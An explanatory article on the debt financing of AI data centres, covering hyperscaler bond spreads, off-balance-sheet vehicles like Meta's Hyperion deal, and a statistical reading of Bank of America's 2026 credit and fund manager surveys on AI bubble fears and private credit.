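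Bank of America blamed a "deluge of supply" for the widening of technology companies' bond spreads in autumn 2025. Between 1 September and 14 November, spreads widened by 48 basis points for Oracle, 15 for Meta and 10 for Alphabet, Edwards reports. By early 2026 the hyperscalers' spreads were more than 25 basis points above those of the overall US investment-grade market, the largest gap in ten years, according to figures Barnes quotes from the asset manager Schroders. Companies kept borrowing, and in March they issued a record $178 billion of dollar bonds, almost half of which came from technology, media and telecoms (ING's *US Dollar Credit Supply* (2026)).

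Such changes sound tiny, but so is the spread itself. A bond's duration measures how sensitive its price is to its yield. With a duration of 8, the price falls by about 8% for each percentage point that the yield rises. Suppose a bond with that duration pays 0.8 percentage points more than a government bond, and the spread then widens by 0.25 points while government yields stay the same. The bond loses about

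8 × 0.25% = 2% of its price.

The spread earns the investor an extra 0.8% a year, so making up the 2% loss takes two and a half years. A widening of 0.1 percentage points would cancel one year of that extra income.

The loss remains on paper if the investor can hold the bond to maturity and the company repays. At a total yield of 5.3%, interest makes up a 2% loss in less than five months. But the investor could have earned 4.5 points of that yield by lending to the government without credit risk. The loss should therefore be compared with the other 0.8 points, which are the entire reward for lending to a company instead.

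Longer bonds lose even more value when spreads widen. The Amazon bond that matures in 2076 paid 1.3 percentage points more than US government debt. A 50-year bond yielding 6% has a duration of almost 16, so if its spread widened by 0.25 points, its owner would lose about 4%, or roughly what a 1.3-point spread pays in three years.

Aldasoro and his co-authors found that private credit funds charged borrowers in AI, data and cloud computing an average of 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers 6.1. Yet the high share prices of AI companies imply that shareholders expect exceptional profits. The BIS economists conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both prices could be right if AI borrowers are about as likely to fail as others and much more likely to succeed enormously. In that case, a lender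 should charge them the usual rate and a shareholder should pay more for their shares. The similar rates are better evidence that lenders saw nothing unusual about AI than that they were wrong.

### Debt that stays off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also have a data centre built without adding most of the debt to its own accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement:

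1. Investors set up a separate company, often known as a special-purpose vehicle, to own the data centre. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake.
2. The vehicle borrows most of the construction money from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions.
3. The hyperscaler agrees to lease the building, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders.
4. The hyperscaler may add a guarantee, so that lenders depend less on the value of the building.

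The hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of paying the capital costs upfront. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but are mostly off the company's balance sheet.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-known example. Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own 80% of a joint venture to develop it, and Meta would own 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta, which had already begun construction, received about $3 billion back. Bond investors including Pimco lent to the project.

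Meta's leases begin when construction ends and run for only four years, with options to extend. Lenders would be unlikely to finance a building of that size on a promise of four years' rent, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta makes up the difference, subject to a cap and certain conditions. In a hypothetical case with an agreed amount of $20 billion, a campus worth $12 billion and a cap of $6 billion, Meta would pay $6 billion and the venture would be $2 billion short. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

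S&P rated the bonds A+, comfortably investment grade, yet they yielded 6.58%, as Goldman (2025) reports in *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new*. A few months later, the hyperscalers' ordinary bonds yielded close to 5%. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points comes to some $400 million a year on $27 billion, a rough measure of what it costs to keep the debt off Meta's books and preserve its right to leave.

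Ordinary leases can have a similar effect on a larger scale. A lease does not count as a liability until it begins, and even then the company counts a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Moody's found that the five hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of data centre leases that had not yet started, Gerut reports, compared with about $420 billion of debt on their balance sheets. Oracle alone had more than $248 billion of these leases. Adding the two totals would overstate the burden, because rent due in 15 years is a smaller burden than the same amount owed today, but leaving the leases out would be worse. Anders Persson, who heads fixed income at the asset manager Nuveen, treats them as debt when judging a company's credit.

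These arrangements also make it harder to know who would lose money in a downturn. BIS says that banks provide funding lines to the vehicles, and that trouble could spread if a vehicle fails to refinance its debt or its lenders call on a guarantee. Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, warns that chips and even buildings could become obsolete before the companies have repaid the debt. FactSet estimates that processors and servers will make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' data centre capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, and companies assume that this equipment lasts five or six years. Hyperion's $27 billion excludes the chips, so obsolescence would hurt its lenders mainly if Meta no longer wanted the building.

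### Why lenders kept buying

The main argument against this worry is that the borrowers are among the strongest companies in the world. According to Bank of America's analysts, debt at the five hyperscalers rose from $356 billion in 2023 to an expected $433 billion in 2025, but their operating cash flow rose faster, from $378 billion to $577 billion, so debt fell from 0.94 to 0.75 times annual operating cash flow. Gillum (2026), in *AI’s New Frontier*, puts the hyperscalers' leverage after their bond sales at 0.4 to 0.7, while the average for investment-grade companies is close to 3. At the end of 2025, the five together had more cash than debt.

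Alphabet's long-term debt quadrupled during 2025, from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion, but it held $126.8 billion in cash. Even if its data centres proved a terrible investment, its lenders would very probably get their money back. The telecom companies of the late 1990s had no such reserves. Persson, who analysed technology companies' debt in those years, recalls that most of the borrowers had no free cash flow and some had no revenue.

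Investors acted as if they agreed. Final orders reached $119 billion for Amazon's $37 billion of dollar bonds, the most ever for a corporate bond sale, and $116 billion for Meta's $30 billion. MUFG also lists Oracle among the top five, with $109 billion of orders, despite its weaker rating. Order books overstate demand somewhat, because investors tend to request more when they expect to receive only part of it. Still, three companies raised $110 billion in six weeks, which they could not have done if lenders had been reluctant.

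The argument is weaker for Oracle. Gerut puts its borrowings at about $124 billion, more than five times its yearly operating cash flow, and Bank of America expected its free cash flow to stay negative until 2029. In response, Oracle pointed to $553 billion in signed customer contracts. For most of the large AI contracts it added that winter, customers were paying in advance or supplying the chips themselves, so Oracle did not expect to borrow more for those. But the contracts' value depends on the customers' ability to pay, and S&P cited Oracle's dependence on a few of them when it cut the company's rating in July.

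The reassuring ratios for the other four companies describe their past finances better than their future ones. In December 2025 Bank of America's analysts expected the five companies' capex to reach $632 billion in 2029, when they forecast operating cash flow of $1.1 trillion. Within three months, forecasts of capex for 2026 had passed $600 billion. If capex reaches that level three years early without a matching rise in cash flow, the companies will have to borrow much more than the analysts assumed.

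None of this makes default at Alphabet or Microsoft likely. Many professional lenders, including Persson, worried instead about whether the bonds paid enough for the full range of risks. Kevin SigRist, who invests $143 billion for North Carolina's public pensions, praised the hyperscalers' strong balance sheets and found yields near 5% attractive. But the pension fund held less of their debt than its benchmark did, because the spreads were "very, very tight".

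## February 2026: the credit survey moves from 9% to 23%

Bank of America published its first credit investor survey of 2026 on 24 February, three weeks after Oracle announced its plan to raise up to $50 billion and two weeks before Amazon's record bond sale. Among investment-grade respondents, 23% named an AI bubble as their top concern, up from 9% in December. It ranked first for the first time.

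### The answers that became public

| Top concern of investment-grade respondents | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bubble | 9% | 23% |
| Bubbles in credit | – | – (overtaken by AI bubble) |
| Companies becoming obsolete because of AI | – | 10% |
| Geopolitics | – | "few" |
| Central bank policy error | – | "few" |

A dash marks a share that news reports do not give. They also do not give any of the high-yield respondents' answers to this question. The word "few" comes from the strategists' note, as quoted by Bloomberg.

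"Bubbles in credit" is the worry that corporate bonds in general cost too much for the risk of lending. It overlaps with the AI bubble, since an investor who thinks AI has made Oracle's bonds too expensive could choose either answer. Some of the 14-point rise may come from people who already feared a bubble in December and had since become more specific about where it was.

Since the two AI answers add up to 33%, the other 67% of respondents chose something else. No other answer can have drawn more than 23%, so at least three others must have split that 67%.

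The leading worry in this survey changes often. During 2025, investors had at different times named trade tensions and a global recession as the biggest risk, according to UNN. In June 2018, European credit investors worried most about bubbles. By August, they worried most about not finding buyers when they needed to sell, according to Bloomberg's *Liquidity Crunch Is the New Bubble Gripping Credit Investors* (2018).

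### Clients expected more borrowing than the bank did

Investment-grade respondents also raised their forecast of hyperscaler bond sales in 2026 from $210 billion to $285 billion, according to Deep News' *Bank of America Survey*. That is an increase of 36% in about two months. The bank's own forecast was $140 billion in early March and rose to $175 billion after Amazon's sale.

Part of the gap may come from differences in definition, since news reports don't specify which companies, currencies and off-balance-sheet deals the bank told respondents to include.

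Even a narrow definition can produce a high total. In *Credit at a crossroads*, the Swiss asset manager Vontobel counted only five companies and expected them to sell $250 billion to $300 billion of investment-grade bonds worldwide in 2026. The same five raised just under $100 billion in 2025.

The two forecasts may also differ because people made them in different ways. An analyst who adds up each company's expected bond sales will miss any that nobody foresaw, as Bank of America's analysts missed Amazon's. An investor can instead start from capex. If the hyperscalers spend $800 billion, the figure Vontobel uses, and borrow a third of it, they will borrow about $267 billion. Nobody outside the bank knows whether respondents reasoned this way, but the method gives a number close to theirs.

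By the middle of 2026, the clients' forecast looked more accurate than the bank's. Neuberger Berman counted about $165 billion of financing up to that point, although this total included other data centre companies and chip makers.

The new debt also raised the hyperscalers' share of a widely used global corporate bond index from about 1.9% in January 2026 to 2.8% in mid-June, according to Vontobel. A fund manager benchmarked against that index had to hold about 50% more hyperscaler debt to match it. Buying less would have been a bet against the hyperscalers. Bank of America did not define "AI bubble", so some respondents may have chosen it because they expected the hyperscalers to issue too many bonds, not because they expected AI to fail.

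### Could new money offset the risk?

Martin and the other strategists did not expect AI to do much damage to the bond market as a whole. They wrote that inflows into bond funds had the most influence on credit spreads and were large enough to offset any weakness in bonds from AI-related risks.

A fund that promises clients it will invest in investment-grade corporate bonds has to put new money into them, whatever its manager thinks of data centres. This buying raises bond prices and narrows spreads. Companies can then sell more debt without offering much higher interest rates.

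The size of the market makes this plausible. Schroders expected companies to sell nearly $2 trillion of US investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to Barnes. If hyperscalers sold $285 billion, all in that market, they would account for about a seventh of the total. The $75 billion that respondents added to their forecast is less than 4% of that total.

Events in early 2026 mostly supported the strategists. Companies sold a record $1.22 trillion of US investment-grade bonds in the first half of the year, and BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* describes demand as strong enough to absorb them on terms that favoured the borrowers. In June, Schroders (2026) found that spreads had narrowed further and that demand, which it attributed to attractive yields, was "easily" meeting the supply.

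Companies sold $115 billion of investment-grade bonds in the week of Amazon's sale, and a large exchange-traded fund that holds such bonds lost 1.8%, according to the Investing.com story *BofA raises hyperscaler issuance forecast on Amazon bond sale*. The supply of new bonds was one possible cause of the loss, and another was the war with Iran, which had begun ten days before the sale.

The inflow argument applies better to the market as a whole than to the hyperscalers, whose spreads had widened by early 2026 even though investors were absorbing very large amounts of new debt. A fund with new money to invest can buy the bonds of a bank or a railway instead of Oracle's.

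Inflows can also reverse. Martin's clients feared this in August 2018, when he described their concern as "a more pervasive rush for the exit". If inflows kept spreads narrow in 2026, withdrawals would widen them, and savers would be most likely to withdraw when bad news about AI was already pushing prices down.

### Two opposite fears about AI

The survey separated two ways AI could hurt lenders. In an AI bubble, AI earns too little to repay the money companies have spent on it. In the other case, which the bank calls corporate obsolescence, AI works so well that companies that borrowed before it arrived lose their customers to it.

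Lenders who financed data centres, such as the owners of Oracle's bonds, would lose money if AI disappoints, while those who lent to companies whose products AI can replace would lose money if it succeeds.

By February 2026, an index of large US software companies had fallen almost 30% from its peak the previous autumn, according to UBS's *What do AI disintermediation risks mean for credit markets?*. UBS attributes the fall to rapid progress in agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which made investors less sure what software companies would be worth in the long run. Lenders care about this too, because a company often repays an old loan by taking out a new one, which it can't get if lenders think the business has no future.

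Private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies. In the week before the survey came out, Blue Owl stopped letting retail investors withdraw money from one of its funds, a decision Fortune (2026) links to the pressure on software debt. Other Blue Owl funds owned 80% of Meta's data centre in Louisiana, so the firm's clients could lose money whether AI succeeded or failed.

Yet only 10% of respondents named obsolescence as their top concern, and the strategists concluded that investors were fairly relaxed about technological disruption. The low figure may have more to do with who answered. Many software companies borrowed when private equity firms bought them, and rating agencies usually put such debt below investment grade, if they rate it at all, so investment-grade investors own little of it. The high-yield respondents would have been better placed to judge the danger, but their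 answers are not public.

For an investor who holds both software and data-centre debt, gains on one may not offset losses on the other, because AI may ruin software companies without making data centres profitable. If AI companies compete so hard that prices collapse, their customers will get most of the benefit, and lenders to both industries will lose money.

### How much a sample this small can show

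If all 54 respondents had been investment-grade investors, 23% would be about 12 people and December's 9% about five. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 54) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The true share among all such investors could then plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 34%.

Testing the rise requires the standard error of the difference between two samples, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance. Reports don't give the size of the December sample. Assuming that it was also 54, the standard error is

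√(0.09 × 0.91 / 54 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 54) ≈ 0.069.

The rise of 14 percentage points is about 2.0 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, a gap that wide would appear by chance about 4% of the time, just within the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. With 35 people in each sample, the rise is only 1.6 standard errors, and it would appear by chance about 10% of the time.

The 23% can't come from a group of exactly 54, because 12 people would round to 22% and 13 would round to 24%. If the 10% who named obsolescence belong to the same group, each person gave one answer and the bank rounded to the nearest whole number, only six group sizes up to 54 fit both figures: 30, 31, 39, 40, 48 and 52. Between 7 and 12 people would then have named an AI bubble. The rise would be 1.5 standard errors for the smallest group and 2.0 for the largest, again assuming equal samples in both months.

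These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample, but they are volunteers. Clients who had strong views on AI or had just bought a lot of Oracle's debt may have been more willing to answer. A larger panel of volunteers could have the same bias.

The calculation also assumes that different people answered in December and February, when many clients probably answered both times. For repeat respondents, the important figures are the share who switched to the AI bubble (*a*) and the share who switched away from it (*b*). The standard error becomes

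√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n).

If the same 54 people answered both surveys, and everyone who named an AI bubble in December did so again, then *a* is 14%, *b* is zero, and the rise is 3.0 standard errors. If everyone who named it in December instead changed their mind, and a different 23% named it in February, the rise is 1.9 standard errors. Repeat respondents could therefore make the rise much more convincing. The bank could calculate the effect if it keeps track of who answered, but it has published only totals.

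Reports on the survey mention at least seven possible concerns, and a sharp rise in any of them might have made news. If each had a 4% chance of moving this far by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25%. The chance of a headline produced by luck is a little lower, because journalists were already watching for fears about AI and would have paid less attention to a jump in another answer.

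Other evidence from the same weeks suggests that credit investors did become more worried. They expected far more hyperscaler bonds than in December, and the spreads on those companies' debt had reached a three-year high, according to Fortune. The fund manager survey gives weaker support. The share of fund managers naming an AI bubble fell from 38% in December to 25% in February. The share who thought AI capex was the most likely source of a credit crisis barely changed, from 29% to 30%, according to The Wealth Advisor's copy of a Bloomberg story. A real increase in worry among credit investors is more likely than not, but it could easily have been 7 points rather than 14, or considerably more than 14.

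The AI bubble's first-place ranking is less certain than its rise. The share of respondents who chose bubbles in credit is not public, but if it were 19%, for example, the AI bubble would lead by about two people in a group of 54, which is less than half a standard error.

### What "top concern" means at 23%

Among investment-grade respondents, 77% named a worry other than the AI bubble, even though Bloomberg's headline called it "credit's biggest scare". A worry can rank first with a modest share of responses when the rest are split among many others.

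Some earlier top concerns drew more than 23% of investors. In February 2019, 30% of high-grade investors chose a global recession, which Martin called the strongest agreement on any one worry since June 2017, when 33% chose credit bubbles. MacroVoices quotes both figures from his note. The 2019 panel had 58 clients, according to BusinessDay, and was about as small as the 2026 panel, so a few people could account for much of the gap between 23% and 30%.

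The question also did not ask how likely a bubble was. Gran (2026), in *Investor Survey*, an article for the investment website The Motley Fool, has a headline claiming that investors consider an AI bubble "more likely" than AI obsolescence. Respondents had only said which worried them more, and worry depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability. Take an investor who sees a 50% chance that obsolescence will cost the portfolio 1% and a 10% chance that a bursting bubble will cost it 10%. The expected losses are

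0.5 × 1% = 0.5% for obsolescence, and
0.1 × 10% = 1% for the bubble.

This investor should worry more about the bubble, even though obsolescence is five times as likely.

A top concern also doesn't show what investors did with their money. Bloomberg's *Global Recession Fears Are Suddenly Stalking the Credit Market* (2019) reports that when fear of a recession jumped in February 2019, the same European investors were spending their cash on newly issued bonds. The fund managers who bought shares in late 2025 while naming an AI bubble as their top concern did much the same.

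### Did the worry last?

No public report of a later credit investor survey seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there is no direct evidence of whether the AI bubble stayed in first place. The bank has probably run more surveys since February, at least three if it kept to its earlier pace. It ran them two months apart in the summer of 2018, and Next Finance describes an older edition that compares October's answers with those from July and May.

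The worry may have persisted despite the lack of coverage. Newspapers are much less interested in a second or third month in first place than in a result they can headline "for the first time ever."

AI may have become less of a concern for investors in the spring, relative to other risks. On 28 February, four days after the strategists wrote that few clients worried about geopolitics, the United States and Israel launched a military campaign against Iran (Jackson, 2026, *Iran war fears push fund managers to most bearish mood*). Ao reported in the South China Morning Post that geopolitics and inflation replaced AI as fund managers' main concerns in March. Credit investors may well have changed their answers too, since they moved into safer bonds when the war broke out.

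By April, credit investors were buying riskier debt again. In the first half of the month, they bought a net $500 million of bonds in the lowest investment-grade tier and sold $7.3 billion of higher-rated ones, according to JPMorgan figures in Bloomberg's *Traders Ready to Put War Behind Them Dial Up Risk* (2026). They were betting that a truce would hold, so these trades are weak evidence of how they viewed AI.

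Evidence from later in the year concerns AI more directly, but none of it comes from a poll of credit investors. In August BNY warned that new doubts about AI capex, or a change in politics or regulation, could widen the spreads on hyperscalers' bonds. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that by October credit strategists were complaining that AI companies gave investors little warning of their bond sales. The strategists also said the borrowing, which they expected to continue for years, was straining portfolios.

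Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that in November 34% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, putting it back in first place. That figure can't substitute for the missing credit surveys, because fund managers' and credit investors' answers had moved in opposite directions between December and February.

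## February and March 2026: fund managers' worry about capital spending peaks and recedes

In the survey of 6 to 12 February 2026, a net 35% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting, up from a net 14% in December and the highest reading in the question's two-decade history. A week later, 23% of credit investors named an AI bubble as their top concern. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran before the next fund manager survey, held from 6 to 12 March. In that survey, the net share who said companies were overinvesting fell to 22%, and the share who named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk fell from 25% to 10%.

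| Reading | January 2026 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are overinvesting (net) | – | 35% or 33% | 22% |
| Are AI stocks in a bubble? | 55% no | 44% yes, 45% no | 38% yes, 51% no |
| AI bubble as biggest tail risk | 27% | 25% | 10% |
| Geopolitical conflict as biggest tail risk | 28% | 14% | 37% |
| AI hyperscaler capex as likeliest source of a credit event | – | 30% | 24% |
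| Private equity and private credit as likeliest source | – | 43% | 63% |
| Cash, share of assets | 3.2% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

A dash marks a figure that news reports leave out.

### Spending plans of $650 billion

The January survey closed on the 15th, before Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reported their results and set out plans for about $650 billion of capital spending in 2026. That was 60% more than in 2025, according to *AI Spending by U.S. Companies Have Fund Managers Looking Overseas for Stocks* (Baccardax, 2026). Bloomberg reports that Microsoft's shares fell the most in almost six years because investors doubted how soon the spending would pay off, while Meta's rose more than 11%.

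Fund managers changed their advice to companies over the same few weeks. The share who most wanted companies to use their cash flow for more capital spending fell from 34% in January to 20% in February. The share who preferred stronger balance sheets rose from 26% to 35%, according to *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows* (Cingari, 2026). The drop in support for capital spending is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the biggest builders of data centres were taking on more debt, and Oracle had announced its funding plan five days before the survey opened.

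More respondents also suspected a bubble. The share who said AI stocks were not in one fell from 55% to 45%, while 44% said they were, a difference of about two people out of 162. Yet the share naming an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk fell two points to 25%. It still ranked first, ahead of inflation (20%) and a disorderly rise in bond yields (17%).

The same fund managers were very optimistic about almost everything else. A net 24% expected company profits to grow by more than 10%, the most since August 2021, and a net 48% were overweight equities. Masoni quotes the bank as calling the mood "uber-bullish".

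In late 2025, managers had named an AI bubble as the biggest risk while buying more technology shares, but this time the worry coincided with selling. Their net overweight in technology fell from 19% in January to 5%, the largest drop since March 2025, and their net underweight in US shares grew from 3% to 22%, according to Mace News. They bought energy, materials and consumer staples instead, along with shares in the eurozone and emerging markets. *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) notes that some well-known global funds had also cut back on the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Alphabet, Tesla and Meta) because of AI spending. Managers' portfolios were therefore consistent with both confidence in the world economy and wariness of the companies building data centres.

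Capex was probably not the only reason fund managers sold technology stocks. A software sell-off wiped out more than $2 trillion in a little over two weeks that month, according to *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Software belongs to the technology sector, so the drop to net 5% includes both managers who thought AI would earn too little and managers who thought it would work well enough to hurt software companies.

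### Two figures of 35%

In the February survey, a *net* 35% of respondents said companies were overinvesting, meaning about 57 more people chose "overinvesting" than "underinvesting". By coincidence, 35% of all respondents, also about 57 people, said they would most like companies to use their cash flow to improve balance sheets.

The managers who gave one answer did not necessarily give the other. One may think companies invest about the right amount and still want an indebted company to repay its debt first, while another may think companies invest far too much and want the money paid out as dividends. The first figure was also a record, whereas the second was up nine points from January.

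Several reports confused the two questions or changed their meaning. Baccardax wrote that "a record 35%" of fund managers were telling chief executives to favour balance sheets over new investment, but that record came from the question about overinvestment. MoneyShow (2026) left out the word "net", as Bloomberg had, and presented the reading as 35% of all respondents. Cingari wrote that companies were overinvesting "in AI", although the question covers companies in general. Lichtenberg reported in Fortune that investors had called companies overinvested for the first time in the survey's history, but Fortune (2025) had already covered November's net 20%. atranicapital and Baxter kept the two questions separate.

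Sources differ on whether February's record overinvestment reading was 33% or 35%. In March, Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cash surge but no equity capitulation* that the reading was down from "a record high of 33% last month". MoneyShow, which reprinted the bank's February chart, gives 35%, as do Bloomberg and atranicapital. Cingari's "nearly a third", published on the day the February survey came out, fits 33% better.

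The bank may have corrected its February figure, or one of the two figures may be a misprint. These reports do contain small errors; the March edition gives cash as 4.2% of assets in its opening summary and 4.3% beside a chart. Nothing published shows which explanation is right, but the difference matters little. Two points represent about three respondents, February's reading is a record either way, and the fall to March's net 22% is either 13 points or 11.

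### Did the war displace AI, or did managers grow calmer?

The war began on 28 February. Jackson (2026), in *Fund managers’ stagflation bets rise as sentiment falls to six-month low*, recounts that it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's energy supplies pass, and pushed the price of Brent crude oil above $100 a barrel. By the second week of March, a net 7% of fund managers expected a stronger economy, down from 39%, and a net 45% expected higher inflation, up from 9%. Their cash holdings had the largest monthly rise since March 2020.

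On the tail-risk question, geopolitical conflict rose from 14% to 37%, while the AI bubble fell from first place, with about 41 of 162 respondents, to 10%, or about 18 of 181. The AI bubble's fall was 3.7 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 times if opinion had not changed. There are two possible explanations for the change in fund managers' answers.

One explanation is that managers feared an AI bubble as much as before but now named the war instead. Baxter (2026) takes roughly this view in *The biggest issues troubling fund managers*, writing that Iran and private credit seemed to have "distracted" investors from AI for now. The other explanation is that managers had become less worried about AI itself.

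A rough calculation shows how much displacement could account for. In February 86% of respondents named something other than geopolitical conflict, and in March 63% did. If the war had drawn people from every other answer in equal proportion, the AI bubble's share would have fallen to

25% × 63 / 86 ≈ 18%.

The war also raised oil prices, so it is fair to count inflation as part of the same shock. Inflation rose from 20% to 23%, which leaves 66% of respondents for all other answers in February and 40% in March:

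25% × 40 / 66 ≈ 15%.

On these assumptions the war explains 7 to 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 to 8 need another cause, such as calmer views on AI or the growing fear of private credit, which 16% named as the biggest tail risk in March. But the assumption of equal proportions may be wrong. Managers who had picked an AI bubble without much conviction, when little else worried them, may have been the quickest to switch. In that case the war could explain the whole fall.

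Two other questions are more useful here because war was not a possible answer to either, so a manager who had merely become preoccupied with Iran would have had no reason to change their response. The net share of managers who saw overinvestment fell from 35% (or 33%) to 22%. The share who said AI stocks were in a bubble fell from 44% to 38%, while the share who said they were not rose from 45% to 51%. If anything, a weaker economy should have made the same spending plans look more excessive. Hartnett and his colleagues concluded that concerns about hyperscalers overspending had "eased".

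Neither change is large enough to be sure of. The six-point change on the bubble question is only 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily have come from a change in who responded, and at least 19 of the 181 people who answered in March had not answered in February. The fall in the overinvestment reading is between 1.1 and 2.7 standard errors, depending on which February figure is right and how many people chose "underinvesting", a number not given in news reports. The same panel answered both questions, so the two results also support each other less than they seem to.

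Falling prices may have helped ease fears of a bubble, because shares that have become cheaper and less popular are less likely to look like part of one. By mid-February the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had lost more than 3% since the start of the year, and managers had already sold much of their technology overweight. The proportion of managers who called owning the Magnificent Seven the most crowded trade fell from 54% in December to 20% in February and 9% in March.

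But the enthusiasm had partly moved to semiconductor shares. In March, 35% of respondents named them globally as the most crowded trade, level with gold. Chip makers' revenue depends on the spending that respondents had called excessive in February.

The war probably caused most of the fall in the tail-risk share in March, and a modest easing of worry about AI probably caused some of the rest. The easing was modest because March's net 22% was still above November's net 20%. Managers also seemed to expect the war to pass. On average they thought Brent would end the year at $76 a barrel, and only 5% expected a "hard landing", meaning a sharp economic slowdown. If a temporary war had pushed AI down the list, AI could move back up once the war faded.

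### Why 63% pointed to private credit

In March a record 63% of fund managers named private equity and private credit as the most likely source of a systemic credit event, up from 43%, while the share naming capital spending by AI hyperscalers fell from 30% to 24%.

That slip is weaker evidence that worry eased than it appears, because private credit took 20 points from the other answers. If they had all lost support in proportion, hyperscaler capex would have fallen to about 19%. Among respondents who did not choose private credit, the share choosing hyperscaler capex rose from 53% to 65%. The sample is too small to make much of that increase, but worry about the debt behind data centres held up better in March than fear of an AI bubble did.

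Private credit had led this question for eight months in a row, Mace News reports. Shah, in *Shadow boxing*, attributes the 63% to two corporate collapses in late 2025 that were unrelated to AI, those of First Brands, a maker of car parts, and Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars. Both had borrowed heavily outside the public bond market, and their failures made lenders wonder what other problems they had missed.

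The two companies' bankruptcies may have sustained the worry about private credit, but they don't easily explain the 20-point jump in March. Private credit had led for eight months by then, since August 2025, and the companies didn't fail until September. In December, when both failures were well known, it stood at 40%, according to LongPort, and by February it had gained only three points.

Software loans are a better candidate. Private credit funds lent heavily to companies that sell software subscriptions, because annual renewals seemed to guarantee that these companies could pay the interest. In early February, new AI agents from Anthropic and other developers made investors doubt that customers would keep renewing, since a business may cancel a subscription if an AI system can do the work.

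Nobody knows how much is at stake. JPMorgan estimates that software makes up 18% of the loans held by business development companies, which are listed American funds that lend to smaller firms. Morgan Stanley's estimate is much higher because it covers more of the small funds that specialise in technology. The share in individual funds ranges from 2% to 50%, according to Vontobel's *Is private credit a bond market problem?*. The loans rarely trade, so lenders largely set the values themselves, and outsiders can't check whether they have marked the loans down enough.

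The trouble spread from loans to the funds' investors. Managers had opened many of these funds to wealthy individuals, a change that Merrill's *Turbulence in Private Credit* (2026) calls a major structural shift. These funds usually let investors withdraw money once a quarter, up to a limit, because they cannot quickly sell loans that run for years. If a $10 billion fund allows withdrawals of 5% a quarter and investors ask for 7%, it pays out $500 million of the $700 million requested, and investors have to wait for the rest. Investors in other funds who read about this have a reason to request withdrawals early, even if their own fund's loans are sound.

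In the first quarter of 2026 investors tried to withdraw $20.8 billion from funds that managed about $300 billion, or roughly 7%, according to Financial Times figures that Vontobel cites. Blue Owl, Blackstone and BlackRock were among the firms that limited withdrawals. Blue Owl suspended withdrawals at one fund in the week after the February survey closed, which may explain why the 20-point jump appeared in March and not in February, when the software sell-off was already under way.

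The war probably added to the worry. The net share of fund managers expecting lower short-term interest rates fell from 46% to 17%, and most private loans have floating rates, so borrowers would get less relief. According to MoneyAM, the survey's measure of credit default risk rose sharply, to net 46%. That rise is better evidence that managers also thought trouble had become more likely than the 63% figure is.

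Borrowers' finances had not deteriorated much. The rating agency KBRA found that credit quality at mid-sized companies held firm over the year to March 2026, with few defaults, and Shah puts the headline default rate at about 2%. Vontobel saw no general strain outside software, and noted that some investors were leaving private funds just to buy listed ones at a discount, which is not evidence about the quality of the loans.

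However, default rates can rise long after borrowers get into trouble. Some private loans let a borrower add the interest it owes to the debt instead of paying cash, so a company can run short of money long before it defaults. Doubts about software also outlasted the March headlines. In mid-May, PIMCO (2026) found that the prices of software companies' loans still reflected the risk of disruption by AI.

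Some of the managers who chose private credit in March were therefore worried about AI, but not about an AI bubble. The survey has no separate answer for software loans, so the number of these managers is unknown. Private credit also finances data centres, such as Meta's campus in Louisiana, and a manager worried about those loans could have picked either answer. By November 2026 the order had reversed, with 38% naming AI hyperscaler bonds as the most likely source of a credit event and 30% naming private credit, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

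## April to August 2026: stocks rally while concern about AI debt grows

When Bank of America polled fund managers again in early April 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran, only 5% named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. By July, 45% did, the same share as in November 2025. Between those two surveys, managers moved into shares at a record pace, and hyperscalers' capital spending replaced private credit as what they saw as the most likely source of a systemic credit event.

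| Survey | AI bubble as biggest tail risk | Rank | Highest other answer | Hyperscaler capex as source of a credit event | Private credit as source | Net overweight equities | Cash, share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 April | 5% | 3rd or lower | geopolitical conflict, 44% | 17% | 57% | 13% | 4.3% |
| 8–14 May | 11% | 4th | inflation, 40% | 34% | 42% | 50% | 3.9% |
| 5–11 June | 28% | 2nd | inflation, 34% | – | – | 38% | 4.1% |
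| 2–9 July | 45% | 1st | inflation, 26% | 48% | 34% | – | 3.6% |
| 7–13 August | 32% | 1st | bond yields, 27% | 38% | 23% | 56% | 3.5% |

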